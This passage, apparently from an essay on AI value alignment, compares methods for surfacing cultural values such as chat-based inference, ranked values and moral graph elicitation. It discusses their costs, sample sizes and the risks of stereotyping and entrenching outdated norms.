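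Ranked values can also distinguish people who give the same answer. Two participants in Singapore both said that neighbours should not pressure each other to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. One ranked educating people with facts first and the other ranked people's freedom to choose first, a difference that an ordinary preference dataset would not record.

### Finding values in conversation

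In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat about their daily lives instead of asking them about their values. The participants talked for several weeks to "Day", a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4 that behaved like a friend. A model then mapped the topics they had discussed and answered Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire as it predicted each person would. In interviews, participants compared the results with their own answers.

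Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that the topic map was accurate, and 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. But when they compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one made by the model and one based on their questionnaire answers, 15 preferred the questionnaire chart. The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Chetvergov and colleagues found a similar bias when models labelled Russian texts.

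The study was small, and most of its measures concern what participants thought of the model. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive explanation may have influenced participants.

The weeks of conversation also added little to what a questionnaire provided. The researchers had a model answer personal questions as each participant would, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how much the answers sounded like them. Answers based on the chats averaged 4.83, while answers based only on 19 questionnaire scores averaged 4.62.

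Conversation can reveal a value that nobody thought to ask about, but only if the subject comes up. One participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the model would base its impression of her on that. The accountant could chat about work and restaurants for a month and mention her parents only once.

Some participants wrote in Korean or Italian, but the model still had to fit their values into Schwartz's 19 categories. The topic map was more flexible, since it linked each topic to the original messages. If the accountant wrote about *xiào* in Chinese, a researcher could find the word in the message even though the chart had no category for it.

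An interviewer can ask about values more directly. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed moral graph elicitation in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* A chatbot asks a person how a model should respond to a difficult question, and what she would consider when making such a choice. It then drafts a "values card" describing these considerations. For the accountant, a card might mention what her parents gave up for her, what help they will need as they grow older, and how quickly she could get home. Like Wierzbicka's paraphrases, the card could describe *xiào* without an English word for it.

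Other participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another has become wiser, and these judgements form the links of the graph. The researchers tested the method on 500 Americans, and 89% felt well represented. A version for Taiwan would need to run the interviews and write the cards in local languages, because a chatbot working in English could record a duty as a feeling of closeness. The choice of voters would also matter, because a group made up mostly of Americans might decide that moving from filial duty to personal freedom was a step towards wisdom.

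### Comparing the remedies

| Method | Who names the value | How researchers categorise it | What it can repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot suggestions and a survey (Muthugala and colleagues) | Chatbots and researchers | English labels, translated | Gaps in a survey or taxonomy | The majority rule excludes minority values |
| Ranking and adding values (Yao and colleagues) | Mostly models, with additions by participants | English labels, translated | Missing questions, answers and reasons | Added values disappear into existing labels |
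| Inferring values from chats (Yun and colleagues) | A model | Schwartz's 19 values | Questions nobody thought to ask | Privacy, and the model's own biases |
| Moral graph elicitation | A model drafts and the participant approves | English descriptions, with no fixed list | Missing reasons and categories | Outsiders may vote a local value down |

These methods could work alongside others. Records of lexical gaps and automatic gap detectors can suggest words to ask people about, and asking a model for four answers that reflect diverse values is a way to get more varied candidate answers.

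Chatbot suggestions cost almost nothing. Re3Culture paid about $15 per participant-hour in China, $18.50 in South Korea and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including recruitment and quality checks. At three hours each, that is $45 to $86 per person. Yun and colleagues paid participants about $84 each for at least four hours.

Discovering a value takes far fewer people than measuring how common it is. If 5% of a community would mention some value unprompted, the chance that at least one of 50 randomly chosen people mentions it is

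$$1-(1-0.05)^{50} \approx 92\%$$

A developer could start with 50 interviews in the local language, without showing participants a list of values, and then add any missing values it finds to a larger survey. Paying participants $84 each would cost $4,200. The interviews would need to include people who rarely use AI, whereas Re3Culture required at least some familiarity with language models.

### Stereotypes and values that change

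Adding a value to a dataset can also encourage stereotyping if models then attribute it to everyone in the community. In Re3Culture, demographic groups within a country differed in their Schwartz scores almost as much as countries did (0.306 compared with 0.354 on average).

Using simulated participants would make stereotyping worse. Yao and colleagues had models play members of each community and found that the models' answers varied less than people's. The models' answers were also usually closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what they personally valued, and closer to the views of people under 45 than to those of older people.

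The distinction between personal and community values also matters when values change. Yao and colleagues point out that people's beliefs about their community may lag behind changes in what its members personally value. If young people in Taipei privately think paying for a carer fulfils their duty, but each assumes the others disagree, a dataset of community expectations would preserve the older rule. A model trained on that dataset could repeat the rule to people who no longer accept it.

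LKValues could also reinforce existing norms because its training examples only explain how a situation supports a Sri Lankan value. Muthugala and colleagues instructed the model that wrote the examples to discard content promoting "anti-Sri Lankan morals". A model trained on them gets no examples of someone reasonably rejecting a value, or of two values in conflict. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

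Developers could reduce these risks by recording who named each value, when and in what words, and by interviewing people who reject it. They could also repeat the interviews every few years. For *xiào*, the dataset would contain the brother's reasons for taking the job as well as the accountant's reasons for staying.
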